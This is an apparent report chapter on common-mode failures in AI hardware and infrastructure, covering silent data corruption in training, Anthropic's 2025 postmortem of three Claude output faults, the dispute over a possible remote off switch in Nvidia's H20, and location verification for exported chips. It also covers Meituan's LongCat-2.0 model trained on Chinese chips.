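Silent data corruption occurs when an individual chip is defective or worn out, even though its design is sound, and sometimes computes a wrong result without reporting an error. The fault may appear only at certain temperatures or under certain workloads. Error correction does not solve the problem, because it protects numbers in memory but does not check whether the chip calculated them correctly.

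Large training runs regularly encounter silent data corruption. Meta attributed six interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. Meta's figure amounts to about one event per 400 years of operation for a single chip, not counting errors that went undetected.

At these rates, every large developer will probably have some corrupted calculations in a long training run. These errors are mostly independent between developers, because a worn-out chip in Google's data center doesn't affect Meta's model. Even when both companies have a faulty chip in the same week, the chips will usually make different errors at different points in the calculation, and nothing biases the two models in the same direction. In the beta-factor model, this kind of fault has a high failure rate λ and a low β.

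In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied how real hardware defects affect a model in training. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its tests. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one at the same time, using software that kept the calculations in the same order. The healthy machines all gave identical results, so any difference on a faulty machine had to come from its defect.

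Researchers compared faulty machines with healthy ones in three ways. In the first, they replaced the faulty machine's results with the healthy machine's after each block of calculations, so that errors could not build up. On the worst machine, nearly 3 percent of the numbers in one part of the attention calculation were wrong on average. On several others, fewer than one in a hundred million were wrong, and three machines showed no errors. The errors often came in bursts.

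In the second comparison, Ma and colleagues let errors build up within a training step and then reset the weights. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1 percent of the gradient's size. In the third, they let errors accumulate over many steps. The loss on the faulty machines was almost identical to that on the healthy one, but the weights gradually drifted apart, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the corruption.

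Different weights do not necessarily make a worse model. When the group fine-tuned an existing model on sets of multiple-choice questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the training examples had been reordered on a healthy machine. The exception was one machine on which the loss jumped near the end of training for a reading comprehension test. The resulting model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model got about 91 percent right. The same faulty machine produced normal models for other tests.

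These experiments may exaggerate the danger because every calculation ran on a faulty machine, whereas in a real run one faulty machine among thousands contributes only a small part of the total gradient. But the measurements slowed the machines down, which probably made errors rarer. The experiments also did not include the long, large-scale training in which developers have reported unexplained jumps in the loss.

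### Detecting a faulty machine

Ma and colleagues tried to catch the errors with checksums, which test whether the rows and columns of a matrix product add up correctly, but this did not work reliably. They concluded that the best method may be to repeat some of the calculations on another machine, as Google did with spare machines when it trained Gemini. Repeating all of them would double the computing required, so researchers have since looked for ways to check less.

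In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao trained small models on a single Nvidia GPU and deliberately flipped bits in the matrix multiplications. Only flips in the exponent had a noticeable effect on the final loss, and faults did the most harm while the chip was computing gradients. In some runs the size of the gradient, normally about 2, rose to between 100 and 10¹⁹, which is easy to detect. Their method repeats the latest training step when it finds a suspicious weight update, and this limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

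Real defects may be harder to spot. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of an Nvidia data-center GPU and recorded about 600 million wrong results. Only 1 percent were infinite or "not a number" (NaN), the special values that simple software checks look for. About half were zeros, and the rest were ordinary-looking numbers. Bit flips were least likely in the exponent, the part that mattered most in Altenbernd and colleagues' tests. Many defects may therefore do little harm, but a detector that checks only for huge values will miss most of the errors.

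Some errors cause lasting damage without a visible jump in the loss. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu et al., 2026) compared faults in different parts of a model. Faults in the numbers used to compute attention scores changed the loss only a little at first but had the largest effect at the end of training. Faults in most other parts of the forward pass caused bigger jumps that faded.

Their system therefore calculates the inputs to the scores twice and compares the results. For the other parts, it looks for a machine whose numbers differ sharply from the others'. It also scales up the gradients, because the important exponent bits of a larger number are more likely to be 1 already, and flipping a 1 to a 0 makes the number smaller instead of enormous. The system slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent. The tests used artificial, temporary faults in models with about a billion weights or fewer. A permanent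 defect could corrupt both copies of a calculation in the same way, in which case comparing them would not detect it.

### Defects in a whole line of chips

Silent data corruption would become a common-mode failure if many chips had the same defect. A design error can cause this because the manufacturer copies it into every chip. Intel's Pentium processors, for example, got certain divisions wrong because entries were missing from a table in the design. The flaw, which came to light in 1994, was in every Pentium that Intel had sold until then.

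A design error in an accelerator would also escape the usual checks. Repeating a calculation on a second chip of the same type would give the same wrong answer, and no machine would stand out from the rest. A different company's chip could expose the error, but Khattak and Mikaitis point out that manufacturers add low-precision numbers in different ways. Correct results from two types of chip therefore already differ slightly, and a small design error could go unnoticed among these differences.

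A manufacturing defect would have more limited effects. If a factory made a batch of chips with weak circuits, many of them might start to fail at a similar age or temperature. The batch could go to several developers, or to a provider such as CoreWeave that rents machines to more than one of them. Those developers would see failure rates rise together, and they might all have to replace hardware in the same month. But the chips would probably fail at different moments and in different ways, so the models would not all learn the same error.

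None of these studies reports a manufacturing or design defect that silently corrupted training across a whole line of AI chips. The closest case is Hopper's FP8 arithmetic, which DeepSeek called a hardware deficiency. All Hopper chips have it, but the error is predictable, and developers can work around it in software.

### Effects on how models behave

None of these sources documents a shared numerical error that changed the conduct or safety of several developers' models. The compiler error on Google's TPUs changed Claude's answers in August and September 2025, but its known effects were on one developer's models. Hopper's limited precision made a model in vLLM much worse at finding details in long texts. This loss of ability could matter for safety if the model missed an instruction in the text, but Kübler and colleagues did not test that.

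Studies of training errors measured losses, weights and test scores. They did not compare how often the models refused dangerous requests or told the truth, so they could have missed a moderate change in either. Ma and colleagues found that the weights can drift while the loss looks normal. However, changing the order of the training examples alters a model's answers about as much as this drift does, and developers accept that as ordinary variation.

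The gradient accumulation error is the most likely of these faults to have had such an effect, because developers often use fine-tuning to teach a model which requests to refuse. A refusal is usually shorter than a helpful answer. If refusals ended up in the shorter micro-batches, the faulty code would have given their tokens too much weight, and the model might have learned to refuse too readily. Anyone with both versions of the code could test this by fine-tuning the same model with each and comparing how often the resulting models refuse.

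## One lab on three kinds of chip: Claude's faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic runs the same Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Two occurred only on TPUs, and the third was in the software that directs requests to servers.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, explains all three faults. At the time, customers reached Claude through Anthropic's own Claude API or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimizations, but Anthropic wants answers to be equally good whichever chip handles the request. It therefore has to check every infrastructure change on all three kinds of chip.

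| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; main fix 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Mainly the Claude API; a few requests on Bedrock and Vertex AI |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25–28 August | Not disclosed | Claude API, TPUs only |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August–2 September | Not disclosed | Claude API, TPUs only |
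| Compiler error | Haiku 3.5 | About 26 August–4 September | Not disclosed | Claude API, TPUs only |
| Compiler error | Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 (suspected) | Until 12 September for Opus 3 | Not disclosed | Claude API, TPUs only |

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

Anthropic was preparing a version of Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once, and had set up separate servers for it. From 5 August, its routing software sent some short requests to these servers by mistake, and they got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers, increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

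The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. Lockwood, who keeps notes on Anthropic's systems, explains that this lets a server reuse work from earlier in the conversation. But users who started on the wrong server tended to stay there.

About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The share of requests affected could have been much smaller, because programmers use the tool heavily. If each conversation has a 0.8 percent chance of going to the wrong server, someone who starts 45 conversations has a 30 percent chance of having at least one that does.

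Anthropic began installing the fix on 4 September and finished by 16 September on its own service and Vertex AI, and by 18 September on Bedrock.

### Corrupted output on TPUs

On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on the TPU servers of the Claude API. An optimization meant to speed up Claude's answers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some programmers received code with obvious syntax errors.

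Anthropic has not said what share of requests this affected. Willison (2025) mentions an earlier notice that Opus 4 and 4.1 had problems for 56.5 hours, which fits the dates in the postmortem. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its checks on new software. A program can easily spot a stray Thai word, but the compiler error was harder to catch because it could replace a good word with a less suitable one in the same language.

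### The compiler error in top-k selection

To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic uses top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.095 and 0.005 and the threshold is 0.99, the program keeps the first three and discards the fourth.

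The program must first find the k most likely tokens, a step called top-k selection. Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread over dozens of chips, and ranking them all exactly takes time. Anthropic used an approximate method that was much faster but could make mistakes among the least likely tokens. Such mistakes normally do little harm, but losing the most likely token is much worse. In the example, if the token with a probability of 0.70 disappears, the program will choose the second-best token about two times in three instead of one time in five.

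Anthropic had found a similar fault in December 2024. Claude on TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature, which controls randomness, was zero. At that setting Claude should always choose the most likely token.

That earlier problem came from mixing two levels of precision. Claude's software calculated the probabilities in bf16, but part of the TPU works natively with 32-bit numbers (FP32). Google's XLA compiler therefore converts some operations to FP32 to speed them up, unless the programmer turns this option off. As a result, two steps that should have picked the same top token could pick different ones.

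Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4001 and 0.4006. In FP32 the second is larger. But bf16 numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 0.002 apart, so both probabilities round to 0.400390625 and the tokens tie. A step working in bf16 might select the first token, while one working in FP32 selects the second. If the program keeps only tokens that both steps select, it may discard the right one.

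Anthropic's engineers added a workaround in December 2024 and found the cause in August 2025. XLA was doing what its settings allowed, so they rewrote their own code to handle precision properly. They deployed the new version on 26 August and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

The workaround had also hidden a separate defect in approximate top-k. For some batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together) and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results. The engineers had repaired the precision problem correctly, but the repair exposed users to an error that had gone unnoticed for eight months.

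The error could also come and go depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic undid the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list Opus 3 as affected until 12 September, more than two weeks after the faulty code went live. Engineers could not reproduce the error on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

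Anthropic's engineers then found that exact top-k selection was no longer as slow as it once was, and switched to it despite a small loss of efficiency. They also worked with the XLA team to fix the compiler. Other developers use XLA, so anyone running approximate top-k on TPUs with a batch size that triggered the bug could have had the same error.

### What the variety of chips did

Neither TPU fault affected Claude on Nvidia or Trainium chips. If Anthropic had relied on TPUs alone, the same mistakes could have affected many more users. But the other chips did not help users whose requests went to a faulty TPU server. Anthropic ended both faults by undoing its own changes, and the postmortem does not mention moving requests to other chips in the meantime.

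Neither TPU fault affected Bedrock or Vertex AI. The faulty configuration went only to the TPU servers of Anthropic's own service, so keeping the services separate may have protected customers as much as the choice of chip did.

Running several stacks also creates more opportunities for mistakes and for attacks. Suppose each stack has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault in a given month. With three independent stacks that each serve a third of the users, the chance that some users are affected is about 27 percent, but the chance that all of them are is only 0.1 percent. The average share of users affected is 10 percent, the same as with one stack, so failures are more frequent but smaller. This helps customers who can switch to another stack during a fault, but customers usually can't tell which chip is handling their request.

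Using different chips did not protect against the routing fault, because the routing software sits above all of them. Some requests went to the wrong servers on all three services, but having separate services again limited the damage. The share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18 percent on Bedrock and was below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI.

Using several kinds of chip also made the faults harder to diagnose. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as saying that each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, creating "a confusing mix of reports". Engineers did not immediately connect a sharp rise in complaints on 29 August with that day's change to load balancing.

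However, the chips explain only part of the delay. The routing fault was the only one of the three active for almost three weeks, and Anthropic still did not find it. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at that stage, so the complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic also blames tests that were not sensitive enough and privacy rules that limited which conversations its engineers could read.

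A later incident suggests that overlapping faults are confusing even without a mixture of chips. In March and April 2026, three changes made Claude Code and two related products worse, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, another had a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and the third told the model to write shorter answers. All three were in the products, not in the software that runs the model on the chips. Each affected different users at different times, so the result again looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

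### Comparing results across chips

A developer that runs one model on several kinds of chip could use each kind to check the others. The ordinary tests that Anthropic relied on in 2025 are poorly suited to finding a fault that affects a small share of requests. If a model normally gets 80 percent right on a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.3 points. A fault that ruins 0.8 percent of the answers lowers the score by only 0.64 points, so engineers would probably not notice it. Claude also often recovers from a single wrong token, which makes the fault even harder to detect.

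A direct comparison would be more sensitive. Engineers could give a TPU and a GPU the same text and compare the candidates for the next token that remain after top-k selection, along with their probabilities. Comparing finished answers would work less well, because Claude chooses tokens partly at random and one different choice can change everything after it. The engineers would need to allow for the small differences in rounding between chips, but a missing top token would stand out. If a fault affects 0.8 percent of requests, checking 375 random requests gives a good chance of meeting it at least once:

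1 − 0.992³⁷⁵ ≈ 0.95

The comparison would have to use results from the servers that customers use. A separate test might have missed the compiler error, which could disappear when the surrounding operations changed. For the routing fault, it would have been useful to compare a customer's server with one known to be set up correctly, and both could have used the same kind of chip. Comparing different kinds of chip is necessary only for defects that all copies of one stack share, and it would still miss errors common to several kinds, such as the biased rounding in FlashAttention.

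A developer can sometimes get the benefit of a second platform without buying more accelerators. To isolate the compiler error, Anthropic wrote a short program that gave wrong results on a TPU and correct ones on an ordinary processor (CPU). A CPU is too slow to run a large model for customers, but it can check a single operation such as top-k selection.

The programmer Mike Hearn, whom InfoQ quotes, noticed that Anthropic's published test for the compiler error only printed its results, so somebody had to read them to see that they were wrong. A test that compared the TPU's answer with the CPU's and failed automatically could run before every release, but it might still have missed this error, which appeared erratically. Anthropic may have had other tests that it did not publish.

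Anthropic promised three improvements after the incident: tests that better distinguish working software from broken software, continuous testing on the servers that customers use, and faster debugging tools. It did not say it would routinely run the same requests on different chips and compare the results. Its standard of equal quality seems to require such a comparison, and the new tests may include one. Automating the comparison could also ease the conflict with privacy, because engineers could see the size of a difference without seeing the conversation.

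### The cost of several stacks

After the postmortem, Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, asked whether Anthropic's flexibility in hardware was "truly worth the hit to development speed and customer experience". His employer competes with Anthropic and supplies it with chips, but the drawbacks he named are real.

In Sozai's interview transcript *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, says the company invested for several years before it could use the three kinds of chip interchangeably for developing models, for its own staff and for customers. It builds its own compilers and a layer of software that assigns each job to a suitable chip. On Trainium, Anthropic runs its own inference engine and writes all its own kernels, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Semafor reported that Anthropic had hired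 engineers who could reverse-engineer the instructions of Nvidia's GPUs, which Nvidia tries to keep obscure.

As with a private fork, this custom software avoids some flaws in public code but gets less outside scrutiny.

Anthropic evidently thinks using three kinds of chip is worth the trouble. In October 2025, a month after the postmortem, it announced that it would use more TPUs and said its three-chip approach helped it to keep improving Claude and maintain its partnerships. In April 2026 it said the variety of chips gave customers "greater resilience". According to *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power* (Liang, 2026), the company's filing for a stock market listing describes a "multi-platform resource pool".

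In July 2026 AMD announced that Anthropic would install up to two gigawatts of its MI450 GPUs, starting in the first half of 2027. Martindale (2026) reports in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* that Anthropic is also helping to design its own chip for running models. If both plans succeed, Anthropic will have to keep Claude equivalent across five kinds of chip.

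OpenAI is moving in the same direction. By July 2026 it had been running GPT-class models on AMD's Helios racks for three months and expected to deploy at massive scale from the end of the year, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*.

With AI, moving a model to a new chip takes much less work. Before committing to AMD, Anthropic had one engineer connect Claude to a rack of AMD's older MI355X chips and tell it to get the machine running. The company had expected a big project. 李 reports in *一周末打通AMD全套适配* that Claude worked through the weekend, and that by Monday the engineer had a chart showing the performance of one of Anthropic's leading models climbing steadily. SemiAnalysis thinks AMD is well placed for this kind of work because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so an AI agent can read and change them.

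In November Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had cut the time needed to adapt the company's software to the MI355X from as much as 12 months to about three days, and that the model had written nearly all the kernels, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*.

The three-day figure covers only one model's prompt processing, the stage in which the model reads its input. Both TPU faults of 2025 arose in the later stage, when Claude chooses the tokens of its answer. The chart from the weekend test showed performance, but a fast kernel can still return a wrong result for certain batch sizes. As writing kernels takes less work, checking them is likely to make up more of the work of supporting each additional kind of chip.

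## China's suspicion of a remote off switch in Nvidia's H20

The faults in Claude's answers were accidental, but a supplier, or the government it answers to, could also disable every chip of one make on purpose. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, raised this fear about Nvidia's H20. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower Hopper chip, for China to comply with American export limits.

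Nobody has publicly demonstrated an off switch in an H20. But American lawmakers and researchers had openly discussed such controls, and a customer cannot easily verify that a chip has none.

### American proposals to track exported chips

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by buying chips through companies in other countries. In May 2025 the Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act to make smuggling easier to detect. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, lead the House version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The website Legis1 reports that the Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to require location verification for exported chips.

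Foster had wanted to go further. Early that month he proposed rules that would stop a chip from starting up without a valid export licence. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the think tank IAPS, also suggests that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips in forbidden places, but only if designers first added more mechanisms to them.

People disagree about whether the bill itself would allow this. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* described it as leaving open the possibility of remote kill switches. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that it explicitly forbids them. But the passage the group quotes only bars interpreting the bill as requiring anything that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still add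 a switch voluntarily, and a later Congress could require one.

### The summons and Nvidia's denial

The US government blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. On 31 July, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors, hidden ways into a system, in the chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report in which the regulator says American experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips have location tracking and a remote shutdown. In its Chinese notice, the regulator more cautiously called the technology for tracking and remote shutdown "mature", which may mean only that somebody could build it. The regulator did not name the experts or publish any test of an H20.

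US authorities secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China, according to a Reuters report summarized in Techzine's *US authorities trace AI servers with hidden trackers*. The devices were not part of the chips.

Nvidia denied the allegation in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs have no such features and never should. He was addressing American lawmakers as much as China. He argued that a switch built into the hardware is a permanent weakness, and that attackers who learn to operate it could use it against every chip that has it. Nvidia's chips also run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so the damage could go well beyond AI. Reber accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because they are optional software that the user controls.

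His historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and that was meant to let the authorities decrypt users' messages. Its best-known flaw worked against the government. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data that gave the authorities access, because the checksum protecting it had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values. The Clipper chip is therefore better evidence that a hardware control can fail than that criminals will take it over.

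### Chinese purchases after the summons

In August 2025 Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Cyberspace Administration told the largest technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for China. Parameter's *Nvidia (NVDA) Stock* links China's restrictions on buying from Nvidia to national security reviews.

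China probably had motives besides security. It wanted customers for its own chipmakers, and the ban on the H20 in April had shown that Washington could cut off supplies without a remote off switch. In July the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology, a remark that reportedly offended Chinese leaders.

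In January 2026 China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. The H200 is more powerful than the H20 but belongs to the same Hopper generation. If the regulator had found an off switch in the H20, it would have good reason to distrust the H200 too. But it may have accepted the risk for commercial work while keeping the chips out of sensitive systems.

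Parts of the Chinese state still want Nvidia's chips. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found Chinese projects worth over $3 billion that involved restricted Nvidia chips. The buyers included state-owned engineering groups and ventures backed by local governments. Some of the projects were only plans, so the total does not show how many chips arrived.

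### Law and sales in late 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July, senators were planning to attach the act to the annual defence bill along with two other measures. China objected, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

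*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the plan the last approval it needed on 3 December. A second measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and a third, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law yet.

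Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China under licence, but it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. At a Senate hearing on the day of Scott's approval, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Nvidia has made its own location software compulsory for some customers. In December 2025 it announced the software, now named Fleet Intelligence, as optional and without a kill switch. A year later it said that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, would have to use it so that the Commerce Department could audit where the chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). This weakens Reber's distinction between hardware controls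 and optional software, since these customers can no longer choose whether to run the software.

### Control through firmware, drivers and licences

A remote off switch needs a mechanism in the chip that can disable it and a signal that triggers the mechanism. Nvidia is well placed to supply the mechanism because its data-center GPUs contain a small processor that runs Nvidia's firmware. The chip accepts only firmware with Nvidia's digital signature, so the owner cannot replace it with their own version.

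Nvidia has used such control before. In 2021 it sold gaming cards designed to slow down when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia announced the limit publicly, and the driver, firmware and chip enforced it together without any remote signal. Nvidia soon removed the limit by accident in a test driver, and programmers later found ways around it.

Sending a signal is harder, because an H20 has no antenna or internet connection of its own. A command has to travel through the owner's network and server, so the owner can block it by keeping the server offline. Nvidia could put a limit into a new driver or firmware version, but the owner would have to install it. An owner who refuses updates also misses security fixes, such as those for the accidental flaws in Nvidia's driver.

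A trigger hidden in the chip before sale would need no cooperation. It could stop the chip on a certain date, or when a secret number appeared in the data. Testing could not rule this out. Trying every value of a 64-bit number, for example, would take about 585 years at a billion values a second. Inspectors would need the firmware's source code and the chip's design, and would then have to check that the chips in use matched them. The Chinese regulator's suspicion is therefore difficult to disprove even if it is wrong.

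A chip with a renewable licence stops working by default after a limited time or a limited number of calculations, unless the owner installs a new permit with a valid digital signature. Keeping the chip offline does not prevent this, though the owner can bring the permit to an offline data center on a memory stick. But the manufacturer would have to build the licensing into the chip before selling it, or persuade the owner to install firmware that adds it.

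| Method | What it could do | What the owner would have to do | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command over the internet | Stop a chip on demand | Leave a connection open | None for the H20 |
| New driver or firmware | Slow or stop a chip | Install it | Nvidia limited mining on gaming cards through drivers and firmware |
| Hidden trigger | Stop a chip on a date or secret signal | Nothing, if the trigger is a date | None for the H20 |
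| Renewable licence | Stop a chip when its permit expires | Install each new permit | Proposals |
| Timing check | Show that a chip is near a known place | Keep it online and let it answer | Demonstration on Nvidia's H100 |

### Location checks based on timing

Satellite navigation is a poor way to find a smuggled chip. The signals often cannot get through a data center's walls, and smugglers can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The leading alternative uses "landmark" servers at known locations. A landmark sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so for a round trip of t milliseconds

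maximum distance ≈ 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres

A chip that replies to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer, because the signal cannot be made to travel faster.

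A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is where it should be, but a slow one may only mean the network is busy. If the owner disconnects the chip, it sends no reply. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report by a Georgetown University research center, concludes that these checks are affordable and would give investigators useful leads. It recommends following up those leads with physical inspections, and warns that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention.

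A smuggler could also try to extract the secret key from a chip in China and put it in an ordinary server in Malaysia, which would then answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead. Their method recognized individual GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

The semiconductor industry's trade group has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

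### Enforcement and the risk of a shared switch

Supporters of hardware controls argue that rules on AI are hard to enforce anywhere else. People can copy a model's weights or code across a border in minutes, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which only a few companies design, with Nvidia far in the lead. A rule built into Nvidia's chips would apply even to a developer who ignored the law. CAIS Action Fund adds that without location checks, the US government must either restrict exports broadly, which helps Chinese chipmakers, or allow more exports and accept more smuggling.

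Supporters can also answer part of Reber's objection. Five organizations could each hold a key, with any three needed to shut down a chip. If thieves have a 1 percent chance of stealing each key in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that they get at least three is about

10 × 0.01³ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for a single key. As with the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, however, the calculation depends on independence. If all five organizations protect their keys with the same software, one flaw could expose them all. A government could also order several keyholders in its own country to cooperate.

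Critics can point out that an off switch gives every chip that has it a new common cause of failure. Stolen keys or a mistaken command could shut down chips used by hospitals and AI developers in many countries at once. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that even location verification without an off switch would create risks for allied countries too. That danger is much smaller, because someone who took over the landmark servers could learn roughly where chips were or raise false alarms, but could not turn the chips off. The software that answers the landmarks might still contain an exploitable flaw.

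Critics also argue that controls drive buyers to other suppliers. The H20 dispute supports this only in part, because China had other reasons to favour domestic chips and some of its companies kept buying from Nvidia. But the mere possibility of an off switch can influence a buyer, since a data center runs its chips for years and American law may change in that time.

Chinese developers who move to Huawei's Ascend chips avoid this risk but become dependent on Huawei and the Chinese government, which suits Beijing. A buyer in a third country would face the same question about Huawei's firmware as about Nvidia's. It might be safest with some chips from each, because Washington and Beijing are unlikely to shut down the same customer's chips at the same time.

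## Training large models on Chinese chips

A Chinese developer that wants to do without Nvidia has to move three kinds of work to other chips. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, a model learns from trillions of tokens. Thousands of chips must exchange gradients at every step for weeks, so one slow or broken machine can delay all the others. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, adjusts the pre-trained model and usually takes much less computing power. During inference, the model answers users, and each copy needs only a small group of chips.

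Chinese chips were used for inference before training. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from October 2025, describes them as already running popular models and just beginning to be used in training. Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, made the strongest claim about pre-training eight months later.

### LongCat-2.0

On 30 June 2026 Meituan announced LongCat-2.0, a language model it said it had trained and run entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips. It did not name the chipmaker, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) reported that Meituan released the weights on 6 July.

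LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion weights, but it is a mixture of experts, a design that divides most of the weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, puts the average at about 48 billion active weights per token and the training data at more than 35 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight and token: a multiplication and an addition to make the prediction, and about twice as many to compute the gradient. The total is therefore about

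6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

If every weight had been active for every token, training would have taken 33 times as much computation. The formula gives only a rough estimate of the size of the run because it leaves out some of the work, such as computing attention scores.

The model card also mentions "millions of accelerator-days". Two million accelerator-days would be 40 days on 50,000 chips. That fits Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's own account, which says pre-training took more than a month. Each chip would then have averaged

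10²⁵ / (2,000,000 × 86,400) ≈ 58 trillion useful operations a second

A much smaller run suggests that this is achievable. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the video site Bilibili pre-trained a model with 1.9 billion weights on 2.8 trillion tokens, using 128 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips for about 28 days. By the same formula, each chip averaged about 103 trillion operations a second. Meituan's chips would have needed only a little over half that speed, and some loss of speed is to be expected when 50,000 chips have to communicate instead of 128.

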